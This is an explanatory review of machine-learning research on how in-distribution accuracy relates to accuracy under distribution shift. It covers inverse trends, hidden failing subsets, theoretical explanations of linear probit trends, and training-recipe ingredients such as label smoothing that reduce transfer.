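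The pattern depended mainly on the task. Almost all of the 42 pairs from DomainNet and Office-Home, which show everyday objects in several visual styles, had a clear trend. None of the pairs from Terra Incognita, which has wildlife-camera photos from four locations, had one, although iWildCam, the study's other wildlife-camera dataset, did. SVIRO, which has computer-generated pictures of car interiors, almost always gave a vertical line, and it supplies 90 of the 172 pairs because it covers ten car models. The share of pairs with a given pattern therefore reflects how the collections were divided up more than how often a user will meet that pattern.

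With each task weighted equally, the average rank correlation between ID error and error on the shifted data was 0.49. This is much weaker than the near-perfect fits on ImageNetV2, but no other measure did better. Once ID error was known, error on artificially corrupted ID images added almost no predictive information. Wenzel and colleagues found no case where higher ID accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted data, and advised people seeking more robust models that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error".

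### Networks that get worse as they train

Teney and colleagues suspected that researchers had missed falling lines because they kept comparing similar models. They went back to Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with tissue from several hospitals, where Wenzel and colleagues had found a vertical line. Shortcuts are likely in this dataset because, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains, traces of how the training hospitals stained and collected their slides can help a model on those hospitals' slides but mislead it on others.

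They started with ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their training, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch. For each network they used ten new seeds and recorded the result after each of ten passes through the training data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. In a second experiment they trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time and penalised similarity between them:

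total loss = classification loss + 10 × diversity loss

The diversity loss compares the copies' gradients, which measure how each copy's largest logit responds to small changes in the features. For a linear layer v = W f + b, that gradient is the row of W for the predicted class. The loss sums the dot products of these gradients over all pairs of copies, so it is high when two copies rely on the same features in the same way. Training with this loss produced 24,000 more classifiers, with a much wider range of ID accuracy.

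Among the ordinary classifiers, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy and lower accuracy at the unseen hospital. The effect was small, with both accuracies varying by only a point or two in close-up plots for one of the unseen hospitals. The diverse classifiers made the pattern much clearer. For several of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital rose with ID accuracy and then fell. For others, the pattern was still hard to see.

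Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten networks in one graph, using only the ordinary classifiers after ten passes. The falling lines disappeared and the vertical line from the earlier study returned. Accuracy at the new hospital varies so much between networks trained with different seeds that plotting them together hides how each one changes during training.

Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. In the invented X-ray example, someone who keeps only networks with at least 89% accuracy at the training hospital never tests the one with 85%, which is by far the best at the clinic. Teney and colleagues cite a real case, in which Lynch and colleagues tuned every method on a new benchmark for ID accuracy. The methods all reached 98–99%, and the team reported neither a positive nor a negative correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. They were unlikely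 to find one because ID accuracy varied so little.

### How common falling lines are

In the first version of their paper, Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022) called Camelyon17 a single counterexample and wrote that they didn't know how common such cases were. The 2023 version adds five datasets, which they say they picked without knowing what patterns to expect, and reports inverse patterns on four. These experiments used standard training methods, including ordinary training, class balancing and mixup, with ten seeds each. Inverse patterns can therefore appear without specially diversified models, although on Camelyon17 they are hard to see without them.

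"Four out of five" covers very different results, which the supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* describes one by one:

| Dataset | Shift | Relation between ID and shifted performance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints, 172 subjects | different years | clear trade-off, within and between methods |
| Waterbirds, composite pictures | link between bird and background reversed | falling, for both fine-tuned and frozen ResNet-50s |
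| CivilComments, toxic or harmless comments | worst-scoring group of comments | trade-off with fine-tuning, almost none with a linear probe |
| Yearbook portraits | different years | mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| Hospital readmissions | different years | mostly rising |

The preprint abstracts are the strongest evidence here because their shift is natural and the trade-off is clear. Waterbirds was built to produce this failure, so its results show that ordinary fine-tuning of an ImageNet ResNet-50 fails in this way, but they can't show how often such failures occur in practice. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the shifted score is the accuracy on the worst-scoring group, which can fall while average accuracy on the same data rises.

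Reviewers objected that the surveys had never claimed a rising line for every dataset. That is a fair description of the experiments, and Miller and colleagues had reported exceptions such as Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues replied that the advice drawn from the surveys went beyond the data. Miller and colleagues had suggested that developers could concentrate on a single metric, and later researchers chose their models by ID accuracy on datasets where nobody had checked for a line. A few real counterexamples are enough to refute a general rule like that, even if they are rare.

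A trade-off may be avoidable even where the line falls. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on Camelyon17, which use additional knowledge about the task, beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest accuracy at the new hospital in their own experiments. The trade-off they found holds among classifiers trained in certain ways on certain features.

### Whether the benchmarks are too easy

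Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, offer another reason why falling lines are rare in the literature. Domain generalization research tries to build models that work on data from sources they weren't trained on, and many of its methods try to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. Yet ordinary training often does best on the popular benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the shifts in these benchmarks leave the harmful spurious correlations largely intact, as in the example of the hospital where relying on the tube was still right 88% of the time. They derive conditions under which a shift does expose reliance on spurious features, and under those conditions accuracy on the line disappears.

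Salaudeen and colleagues then checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, the field's two main benchmark suites. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which by this reasoning makes them unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They call such benchmarks misspecified. To build better ones, they suggest, among other things, using natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change the relation between a feature and the label. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise against averaging results over several datasets, because the average can hide a dataset with a falling line.

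If most test sets collected from new hospitals, places or years still show a rising line, the audit may also suggest that most shifts users meet are harmless in this respect. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) supports this reading with a small simulation. It compares a linear model that uses only a causal feature with one that also uses features merely associated with the outcome. The model with all the features predicts better when those associations are the same in the test data, but worse when their sign flips. In the real datasets that Nastl and Hardt had examined earlier, such associations hardly changed, so using every feature gave better predictions.

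Both sides can be right because they use benchmarks for different purposes. A collection of typical shifts helps estimate how well a model will usually do, but it is a poor stress test for a hospital that needs to know how the model does when the tubes are absent.

### Failures hidden inside a rising line

Models with higher ID accuracy may do worse on part of the test set even when they do better on the whole. Suppose three networks, ordered from lowest to highest ID accuracy, get 5, 6 and 7 of ten pictures right. They get 2, 4 and 6 right on six of the pictures, but 3, 2 and 1 right on the other four. The network with the lowest total would be the best choice for anyone whose own pictures resemble those four.

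Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

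Here S is the desired subset size and λ sets how strictly the search keeps to it. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The table shows the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
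| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife camera at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On all the chest X-rays together, the correlation was 0.86. On the 55,000 selected ones it was −0.60.

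A search through thousands of examples can find some on which good models fail by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. When the two groups came from entirely different families of architecture, the correlation on the X-rays changed in strength but stayed negative. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect wasn't just selecting the hardest examples. These checks make it unlikely that the subsets reflect chance differences in a few training runs.

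The large shares in the table are easy to misread, and they don't show how serious the failures are. An article from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That result describes the group of patients as a whole, not necessarily each patient in it. Adding pictures that every network gets right makes a subset larger without changing the direction of the trend. With 20 such pictures added to the four in the example above, the networks score 23, 22 and 21 out of 24. The correlation is still perfectly negative, but the gap between the best and worst networks shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 8.

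The size of the subset also limits how much accuracy a better model can lose on it. If the model gains 10 points on the 16,433 X-rays outside the subset, it can lose at most 3 points on the 55,000 inside it before its overall accuracy falls. A 3-point loss on most patients would still matter to a hospital, but it is much milder than the correlation of −0.60 might suggest.

A negative correlation also does not show what causes it. Wrong labels could contribute, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and have it marked as an error. The test with the hardest examples covers only cases that nearly all models get wrong. Running the same search on held-out in-distribution images would help to show how much of the effect depends on distribution shift.

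For vision-language models, which include CLIP, accuracy on the ID data was instead positively correlated with accuracy on the selected subsets. These models were tested without further training on the datasets, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This would fit the idea that the other models had learned shortcuts from their particular training sets. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking the correlation as a sign of robustness, because both sets may be equally unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

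Such a subset helps someone choose a model only if they can tell in advance whether their own pictures belong to it. On the wildlife camera, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones tended to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues compared patient records and found small but statistically significant differences, for example in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. One category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. This is some evidence that the subset isn't arbitrary, but a difference of that size would hardly help a hospital identify the patients a more accurate model would serve worse.

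## What theory says about the line, and about comparing two models

Classical learning theory gave little reason to expect a line. As Miller and colleagues explain, its results only limit the gap between two accuracies:

|accuracy on old data − accuracy on new data| ≤ distance between the two distributions

Models lost up to about 14 points on ImageNetV2, so the distance between it and ImageNet must be at least that large. If the distance is exactly 14 points, a model with 76.13% on ImageNet could score anywhere from 62% to 90% on ImageNetV2, and one with 80.86% could score anywhere from 67% to 95%. The ranges overlap too much for a bound of this kind to determine which model would do better. Explaining the line requires further assumptions about the models or the data.

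### Similar models and similar data

The simplest explanation is that the new test set contains a different mix of easy and hard pictures. Recht and colleagues proposed this for CIFAR-10, as an illustration rather than a full account. Suppose every model makes twice as many errors on hard pictures as on easy ones. Three models that score 90%, 80% and 70% on easy pictures then score 80%, 60% and 40% on hard ones. If half of the old test set is hard, they score 85%, 70% and 55% on it. If four fifths of the new one is hard, they score 82%, 64% and 46%. Each 15-point gap between models on the old set becomes an 18-point gap on the new one, so the models lie on a line with slope 1.2.

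Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replaced the easy and hard pictures with two conditions that one can check on real models. One condition, which they call dominance, is that a more accurate model rarely fails on a picture that a less accurate model gets right. The dominance probability of a pair is the share of pictures that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate model gets wrong. If it is zero for every pair, the models are ordered.

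The other condition is closeness. Take any three models and sort the pictures by which of the three get them right, which gives eight groups. Two of these don't matter, the pictures that all three get right and those that all three get wrong, because a change in their size moves all three models up or down equally. For each of the other six, the group's share q of the new data has to stay near its share p of the old data:

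(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

Suppose ordered models A, B and C have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. B gets everything right that A does, plus another 10% of the pictures, and C gets a further 10% right. If each of these added groups makes up 12% of the new data, accuracy there rises by 12 points from A to B and again from B to C, so the line has slope 1.2. The line bends only if the two groups' shares change by different factors, and closeness limits how much those factors can differ.

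Mania and Sra constructed examples to show that neither condition is enough alone. In one, the models are ordered on both datasets, but the share of images that B gets right and A gets wrong quadruples on the new data, and the share that only C gets right falls to zero. The accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts B 20 points above the line through A and C. In the other, the two datasets are as close as ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models make their errors independently. Their accuracies change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. B goes from 10 points better than A to 7.3 points worse, and lies 16.3 points below the line through A and C. If the models were ordered, B could be at most 5.5 points off the line.

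Real ImageNet models are far from independent. Among 66 of them, every pair had a dominance probability below 9%, and 76% of pairs were below 5%. Mania and Sra also compared the sizes of 274,560 groups on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Apart from constants of 0.5 and 0.8 points, no group shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%. For three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of up to 5%, these limits guarantee that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three.

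That is enough to explain a rough line, but it doesn't show which of two similar models is better. Suppose torchvision's V1 weights get 5% of ImageNet pictures right that the V2 weights get wrong. V2 must then get 9.7% right that V1 gets wrong, since it is 4.7 points ahead. In the worst case, the first group would grow by 38% and the second would shrink by 31%. They would then make up 6.9% and 6.7% of the new pictures, and V2 would be slightly worse. Mania and Sra found much narrower limits for 95% of the groups, with growth of at most 25% and no shrinkage beyond the constant. Within those limits, V2 would stay at least 2 points ahead, even with the constants counted against it.

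The conditions are sufficient for a line but may not be necessary. On CIFAR-10.1, some groups grew so much that the guarantee is nearly useless, yet the models lie very close to a line. Mania and Sra also say they don't know whether models are so similar because of their training data, their architectures or something else. A network that gets unusual pictures right can leave the line even when the datasets are close, and they guess that this is what CLIP does. A training recipe could have the same effect if it changes which pictures a network gets right, and not just how many.

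### A Gaussian model of the probit line

Miller and colleagues offer a different explanation, which also shows why a line might be straight on the probit scale. Their model is deliberately much simpler than real pictures. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each picture is a list of d numbers:

x = yμ + noise

Here μ is the centre of the positive class, and each number has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ computes the score θ·x and predicts the class from its sign.

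For a positive picture, the score has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right if the score is above zero, which has probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Negative pictures are the mirror image and give the same result. The probit transform undoes Φ, so

probit of old accuracy = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the noise by γ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

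probit of new accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of old accuracy + (β/(γσ)) × cos(θ, Δ)

The cosine measures how closely the directions of θ and Δ match. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. With 100,000 dimensions that is about 0.003, so the last term nearly vanishes. Every classifier then lies near the same line, with slope α/γ, whatever method produced its weights.

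In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the predicted slope is 0.7. A classifier with 84.1% accuracy should fall to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% to 91.9%. Linear classifiers followed this prediction, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the model accounts for the straightness of real trends better than for their position, because its predicted line always passes through 50% on both axes, while the fitted line for ImageNetV2 has an intercept of −0.309.

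The theory also suggests what should break the linear trends. The cosine is small only if θ is unrelated to Δ. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a Δ that hurts some much more than others. Pretraining on other data can instead put a network above the line, because those data may contain information about the shift.

The effect of a shift also depends on how noisy each of the d numbers is. Suppose some are much noisier than others in the old data, and the shift adds the same amount of noise to all of them. The added noise most reduces the reliability of the numbers that were least noisy, so two classifiers with equal ID accuracy can lose different amounts of accuracy. In this setting, ridge regularisation, a form of weight decay, makes classifiers more robust than the line predicts. The same part of a training recipe can therefore be neutral under one shift and important under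 another. The earlier experiment with correlated noise on CIFAR-10 pictures supports this part of the theory.

### When fitting wrong labels reverses the trend

*Accuracy on the wrong line* describes conditions under which higher ID accuracy goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. Its theory also concerns a linear classifier, but divides the features into signal features, which determine the true label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so a classifier that ignored them would be just as accurate on the shifted data.

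Suppose the classifier gives non-zero weight to k nuisance features. The theorem requires three things:

- Each of these weights has a size between τ and M, so none is negligible.
- On average, the shift pushes the nuisance features against the classifier's weights, with a strength of at least γ per unit of weight.
- No picture that the classifier calls positive has a score above τγk.

The shift lowers the score by at least τγk on average. A positive picture whose score starts below that amount will therefore tend to end up on the wrong side of zero. If C is the highest score and σ measures how much the shift varies from picture to picture, the probability that a positive picture changes sides is at least

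1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With the invented values τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the bound rises from 67% for 100 nuisance features to 98% for 200, because many small dependences add up to a large one. These figures aren't overall error rates, since the same shift makes negative pictures less likely to be misclassified. An extended version of the theorem covers shifts that push different pictures in different directions.

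A classifier might come to depend on so many irrelevant features because it has fitted wrong labels. Signal features point to a picture's correct label, so to reach zero training error, the classifier has to fit each mislabelled picture using irrelevant details that single it out. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger training set contains more such pictures to memorise. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data raised ID accuracy with or without wrong labels. It also raised accuracy on shifted data when the labels were clean, but lowered it when some were wrong.

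*Accuracy on the wrong line* reports the same pattern in two sets of images. One is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a small network has to classify as below five or not. The researchers flipped some of the labels at random and gave each digit a colour that partly depended on its label. They trained every network to zero training error. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between label and colour. ID accuracy and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but one fell as the other rose when many were flipped.

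The larger experiment used satellite pictures from Functional Map of the World (fMoW), altered so that the region of the world partly predicted the label. The researchers fine-tuned more than 400 networks, including ResNet-50s, from ImageNet weights, with different learning rates, weight decays and widths:

| Labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
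| correct | perfect | rising |
| noisy, with probability 0.5 | perfect | falling |
| noisy, with probability 0.5 | imperfect | rising, but less clearly |

The networks with an imperfect fit were stopped early in training, more strongly regularised or narrower. Early stopping and regularisation are parts of a training recipe, so the recipe helped to determine whether the trend rose or fell on the same data. Without noisy labels, the link between region and label didn't reverse the trend, though further tests suggest that the link was also necessary. The label noise was extreme, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works in real networks, but not that it is strong enough to matter on ordinary datasets.

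### From many models to one pair

Someone who has to choose between V1 and V2 needs to know how often the more accurate of two models does worse on shifted data. A correlation doesn't answer that directly. Salaudeen and colleagues, in their work on hidden subsets, define a line by a tolerance ε that holds for every model f:

|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

If a is positive, this guarantees that the model with higher ID accuracy also does better on shifted data only when the two ID accuracies differ by more than 2ε on the probit scale. Torchvision's two ResNet-50 checkpoints differ by 0.162, so ε would have to be below 0.081 to guarantee their order. The correlation can still be high when ε is larger than that. It is at least roughly 1 − ε/(|a| × s), where s is the standard deviation of the models' shifted accuracies on the probit scale. If ε is 0.1 and a is 1,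 the correlation is at least about 0.8 when s is 0.5, and 0.9 when s is 1.

A single model also has little effect on a correlation computed over a large collection. Salaudeen and colleagues trained enough models per dataset that adding one more changed the correlation by less than 1%. This makes the estimate stable, but one pair of models that departs from the trend would barely change it.

An example with assumed numbers gives a sense of the odds. Suppose that the models' probit ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, the line has slope 1, and the correlation is 0.95. The residuals, which are the models' vertical distances from the line, then have a standard deviation of

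0.5 × √(1 − 0.95²) / 0.95 ≈ 0.164

Each residual's standard deviation of 0.164 is about as large as the predicted gain of 0.162. If the two residuals are independent and normally distributed, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.164 × √2, or 0.232. The more accurate model does worse on shifted data if this difference more than cancels the gain, which has a probability of Φ(−0.162/0.232), about 24%. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

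| Correlation | R² | Standard deviation of residuals | Chance that the better ID model does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.032 | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.071 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.164 | 24% |
| 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.297 | 35% |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.612 | 43% |

The top row has the R² that Miller and colleagues found for ImageNetV2, and the bottom row has the one they found for Camelyon17. Under these assumptions, a gain of 4.7 points is almost certain to carry over to a close copy of ImageNet, but at a new hospital, ID accuracy is only slightly better than chance for choosing between two such models. The chance of a wrong choice is almost five times as high at a correlation of 0.95 as at 0.99, though the two look similar in a scatter plot.

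These odds apply to two models drawn at random from the collection. The two checkpoints in a pair have the same architecture, so they aren't a random draw. If part of a model's residual comes from its architecture, that part is the same for both checkpoints and cancels out when they are compared. In the example with correlation 0.95, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 24% to 16% if the two residuals have a correlation of 0.5, and to 6% if their correlation is 0.8.

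A recipe effect doesn't cancel. Suppose the newer recipe moves every network by an amount e relative to the line. The chance becomes

Φ(−(0.162 + e) / (0.164 × √(2(1 − c))))

where c is the correlation between the residuals apart from this effect. With c at 0.8, an e of −0.1 raises the chance from 6% to 27%, and an e of −0.2 raises it to 64%. Beyond −0.162, the newer weights are more likely to be worse than better, and the more similar the checkpoints are otherwise, the more certain that becomes. The scatter in a survey may give no warning of this. If nearly all its models used older recipes, a cost specific to the new recipe would hardly have contributed to the scatter.

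### Why the range of models matters

The correlation also depends on which models a survey includes. In the example, suppose the average model has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.5%. A standard deviation of 0.5 then means that about two thirds of the models score between 61% and 90%. Now keep the same line and the same residuals, but include only models close to the average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. About two thirds of these score between 75.5% and 81.3%. The correlation drops from 0.95 to

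0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.164²) ≈ 0.52

The correlation between ID and out-of-distribution accuracy weakens when the models compared have similar ID accuracy, because the differences in ID accuracy are then smaller than the scatter around the line. Statisticians call this range restriction. Most people choose among good models, so they compare models within a narrow range even when the published correlation comes from a wide one.

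Choosing models by ID accuracy lowers the correlation and makes the slope harder to estimate, but it doesn't systematically flatten the line. With 20 models, the standard error of the slope is about 0.07 in the wide range and 0.37 in the narrow one. Range restriction alone therefore doesn't explain why Fang and colleagues found nearly flat lines above 70% ImageNet accuracy on several tasks. Either the trend really levels off there, or the slopes are imprecise because they rest on so few networks.

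### A rising line with a harmful recipe

The trend across architectures can be strongly positive even if a training recipe lowers accuracy on shifted data for every architecture. The four models below illustrate this with invented accuracies.

| Model | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Distance from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| small network, older recipe | 60% | 50% | +1.9 |
| small network, newer recipe | 64% | 49% | −2.9 |
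| large network, older recipe | 80% | 70% | +2.9 |
| large network, newer recipe | 84% | 69% | −1.9 |

Across all four models, the correlation is 0.97 and the line has a slope of 0.95. At that slope, a gain of 4 points in ID accuracy should bring a gain of 3.8 points on shifted data. But in both architectures, the newer recipe gains 4 points of ID accuracy and loses 1 point on shifted data. The correlation is high almost entirely because the architectures differ by 20 points on both tests.

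Each recipe has its own line with slope 1 and a perfect fit. Shifted accuracy is 10 points below ID accuracy with the older recipe and 15 points below with the newer one. Switching to the newer recipe raises a network's ID accuracy by 4 points but lowers its shifted accuracy by 1 point, because the newer recipe's line is 5 points lower. A survey that used only one recipe would show a perfect fit but not this loss.

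This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Teney and colleagues found a real case on Camelyon17, where combining results from networks with different random seeds hid a falling trend within individual networks. For torchvision's weights, the groups would be architectures.

Testing the same two recipes on several architectures can separate a recipe effect from ordinary scatter. Suppose ten checkpoint pairs all have the ID gain from the main example, and each has an independent 24% chance of doing worse on the new data with the newer weights. Typically two or three pairs would do worse, and eight or more would do so only about three times in 10,000. Eight or more losses would therefore be strong evidence that the newer recipe itself lowers accuracy on the new data, even if a survey had found a correlation of 0.95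 across architectures.

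## Experiments that change one ingredient of the training recipe

Researchers can test whether part of a recipe does harm by training the same network with and without it. Most such experiments measure transfer to new classes. Several ingredients that raise ImageNet accuracy make a network's frozen features less useful for other tasks.

### Sixteen networks with the same recipe

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks whose ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They used the 12 datasets that Fang and colleagues later traced to the web, whose training sets ranged from 2,040 pictures of flowers to 75,750 pictures of food. They evaluated each network with a linear probe, by fine-tuning it, and by training it from scratch on the new dataset.

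The team averaged log odds instead of plain accuracies. Like the probit scale, log odds give a gain near 100% more weight than the same gain near 50%. For an accuracy p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 80% has log odds of 1.39, and 90% has 2.20.

The team trained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same recipe. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 for fine-tuning, but 0.55 for networks trained from scratch.

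With the public checkpoints of these architectures, the correlation for linear probes was 0.37, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The best public features came from a ResNet-152 with 76.8% ImageNet accuracy, although a public Inception-ResNet v2 had 80.4%. Retraining with the shared recipe improved average transfer for 15 of the 16 networks. It raised the best log odds from 1.35 to 1.58, roughly equivalent to raising accuracy from 79% to 83%. The public checkpoints differed in recipe as well as architecture, and the recipe differences were enough to hide a nearly perfect trend.

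Kornblith, Shlens and Le traced the problem to four choices in the recipe for Google's Inception networks:

- label smoothing
- dropout, which sets random penultimate features to zero during training
- an auxiliary head, which is a second classifier attached to a middle layer during training
- the lack of a scale parameter in batch normalisation, a step that standardises each feature

They reversed these choices one after another in several Inception networks, which changed ImageNet accuracy by about a point or less. Under a linear probe, the best settings outperformed the default by about as much as the best of the 16 networks outperformed the worst, and those two networks are 9 points apart on ImageNet.

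Some regularisation helps. Networks trained without weight decay did much worse on ImageNet and on every transfer dataset except aircraft. Regularised networks often transferred better before they reached their best ImageNet accuracy, but on most datasets the best unregularised checkpoint still beat all the regularised ones, so training too long doesn't fully explain the harm to transfer.

Fine-tuning made the differences much smaller. Removing label smoothing still helped a little. Dropout and the auxiliary head sometimes improved results, but only when they were also used during fine-tuning, so they may not have produced better starting weights.

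### Nine losses on one network

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, followed this up with a more systematic experiment on ResNet-50. They compared nine losses and regularisers, tuned each for ImageNet, and trained eight networks with each. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and linear-probe accuracy on three of the eight transfer datasets.

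| Loss | What it changes | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | – | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | moves some probability to the wrong classes | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Dropout | removes random penultimate features | 77.5% | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question | 77.9% | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
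| Extra weight decay | shrinks the last layer's weights more strongly | 77.7% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Logit penalty | penalises large logits | 77.7% | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Logit normalisation | rescales the logits to a fixed length | 77.8% | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Cosine softmax | uses only the angle between features and class weights | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | replaces cross-entropy with squared differences | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

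Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses, but the best or joint best linear-probe accuracy on seven of the eight datasets. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered linear-probe accuracy by 5.5 points on cars and by 2 to 3 points on the 102 kinds of flower. With eight networks trained per loss, the standard errors on ImageNet were at most 0.06 points, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain these differences.

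The exception was the pets dataset, where label smoothing gained 0.9 points. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so the dataset only partly tests new classes. The car dataset covers 196 makes and models, none of which is an ImageNet class.

The results were similar for a second architecture, Inception v3, where label smoothing lowered accuracy on cars from 64.4% to 60.3%. They also held for chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet's images. On a test set of 22,431 X-rays, label smoothing lowered the AUROC for five conditions by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

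When the images changed but the classes stayed the same, the ranking was nearly reversed. Ordinary cross-entropy scored 65.0% on ImageNetV2, and the other losses scored between 65.3% and 65.9%. These networks are close to the probit line fitted earlier to other networks, which predicts 65.2% for a network with 77.0% on ImageNet and 66.2% for one with 77.9%. The alternative losses also did better on most of the sketches, renditions and corrupted pictures. Someone who tested them only on ImageNet's own classes would conclude that they improve robustness, and wouldn't see that they do worse on new classes.

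### Why fine-tuning removes most of the difference

After fine-tuning, accuracy over the eight datasets averaged 86.2% for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, 86.3% with label smoothing, and 86.4% with the best alternatives. Under a linear probe, networks trained with cosine softmax were 23.6 points behind those trained with cross-entropy on cars, but both reached 91.3% after fine-tuning. On SUN397, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, cosine softmax remained 6.5 points behind even after fine-tuning.

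To see where the networks differ, Kornblith and colleagues compared them layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA measures how similar a layer's outputs are for each pair of pictures, and then how well these similarities match between the two networks. A perfect match gives 1, and rotating or rescaling the features doesn't affect the result.

Most layers were very similar whatever the loss, and only those in the last third of the network differed consistently. Fine-tuning changes these layers most, so it can largely overwrite the differences. Someone who plans to fine-tune therefore has much less reason to avoid label smoothing than someone who plans to use frozen features.

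A linear probe can therefore also be a poor way to choose a network for fine-tuning. In *Which Model to Transfer?*, Renggli, Pinto and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 46 public models on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled pictures each. Choosing by linear probe worked rather poorly when the candidates were all different architectures trained on ImageNet, and choosing by ImageNet accuracy often missed the best network when the candidates included some trained on specialised data. Neither score is a reliable substitute for a fine-tuning trial on the task.

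### Class separation

Kornblith and colleagues looked for a property of the penultimate features that would explain both the gain on ImageNet and the loss elsewhere. They settled on class separation:

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance over all pictures)

The distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. R² would be 1 if the feature vectors of all pictures in a class pointed in the same direction and different classes had different directions. This R² is unrelated to the one that measures how well a line fits.

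Suppose the features have only two dimensions. The features of two whippet pictures point at 0° and 40°, and those of two goldfish pictures at 50° and 90°. The average distance, counting each picture's zero distance to itself, is 0.117 within classes and 0.275 overall, so R² is 0.57. If the second whippet moves to 20° and the first goldfish to 70°, R² rises to 0.91. A boundary at 45° separates the classes perfectly in both cases, but with a wider margin in the second. However, the two whippets are now harder to tell apart, which matters if the next task is to identify individual whippets.

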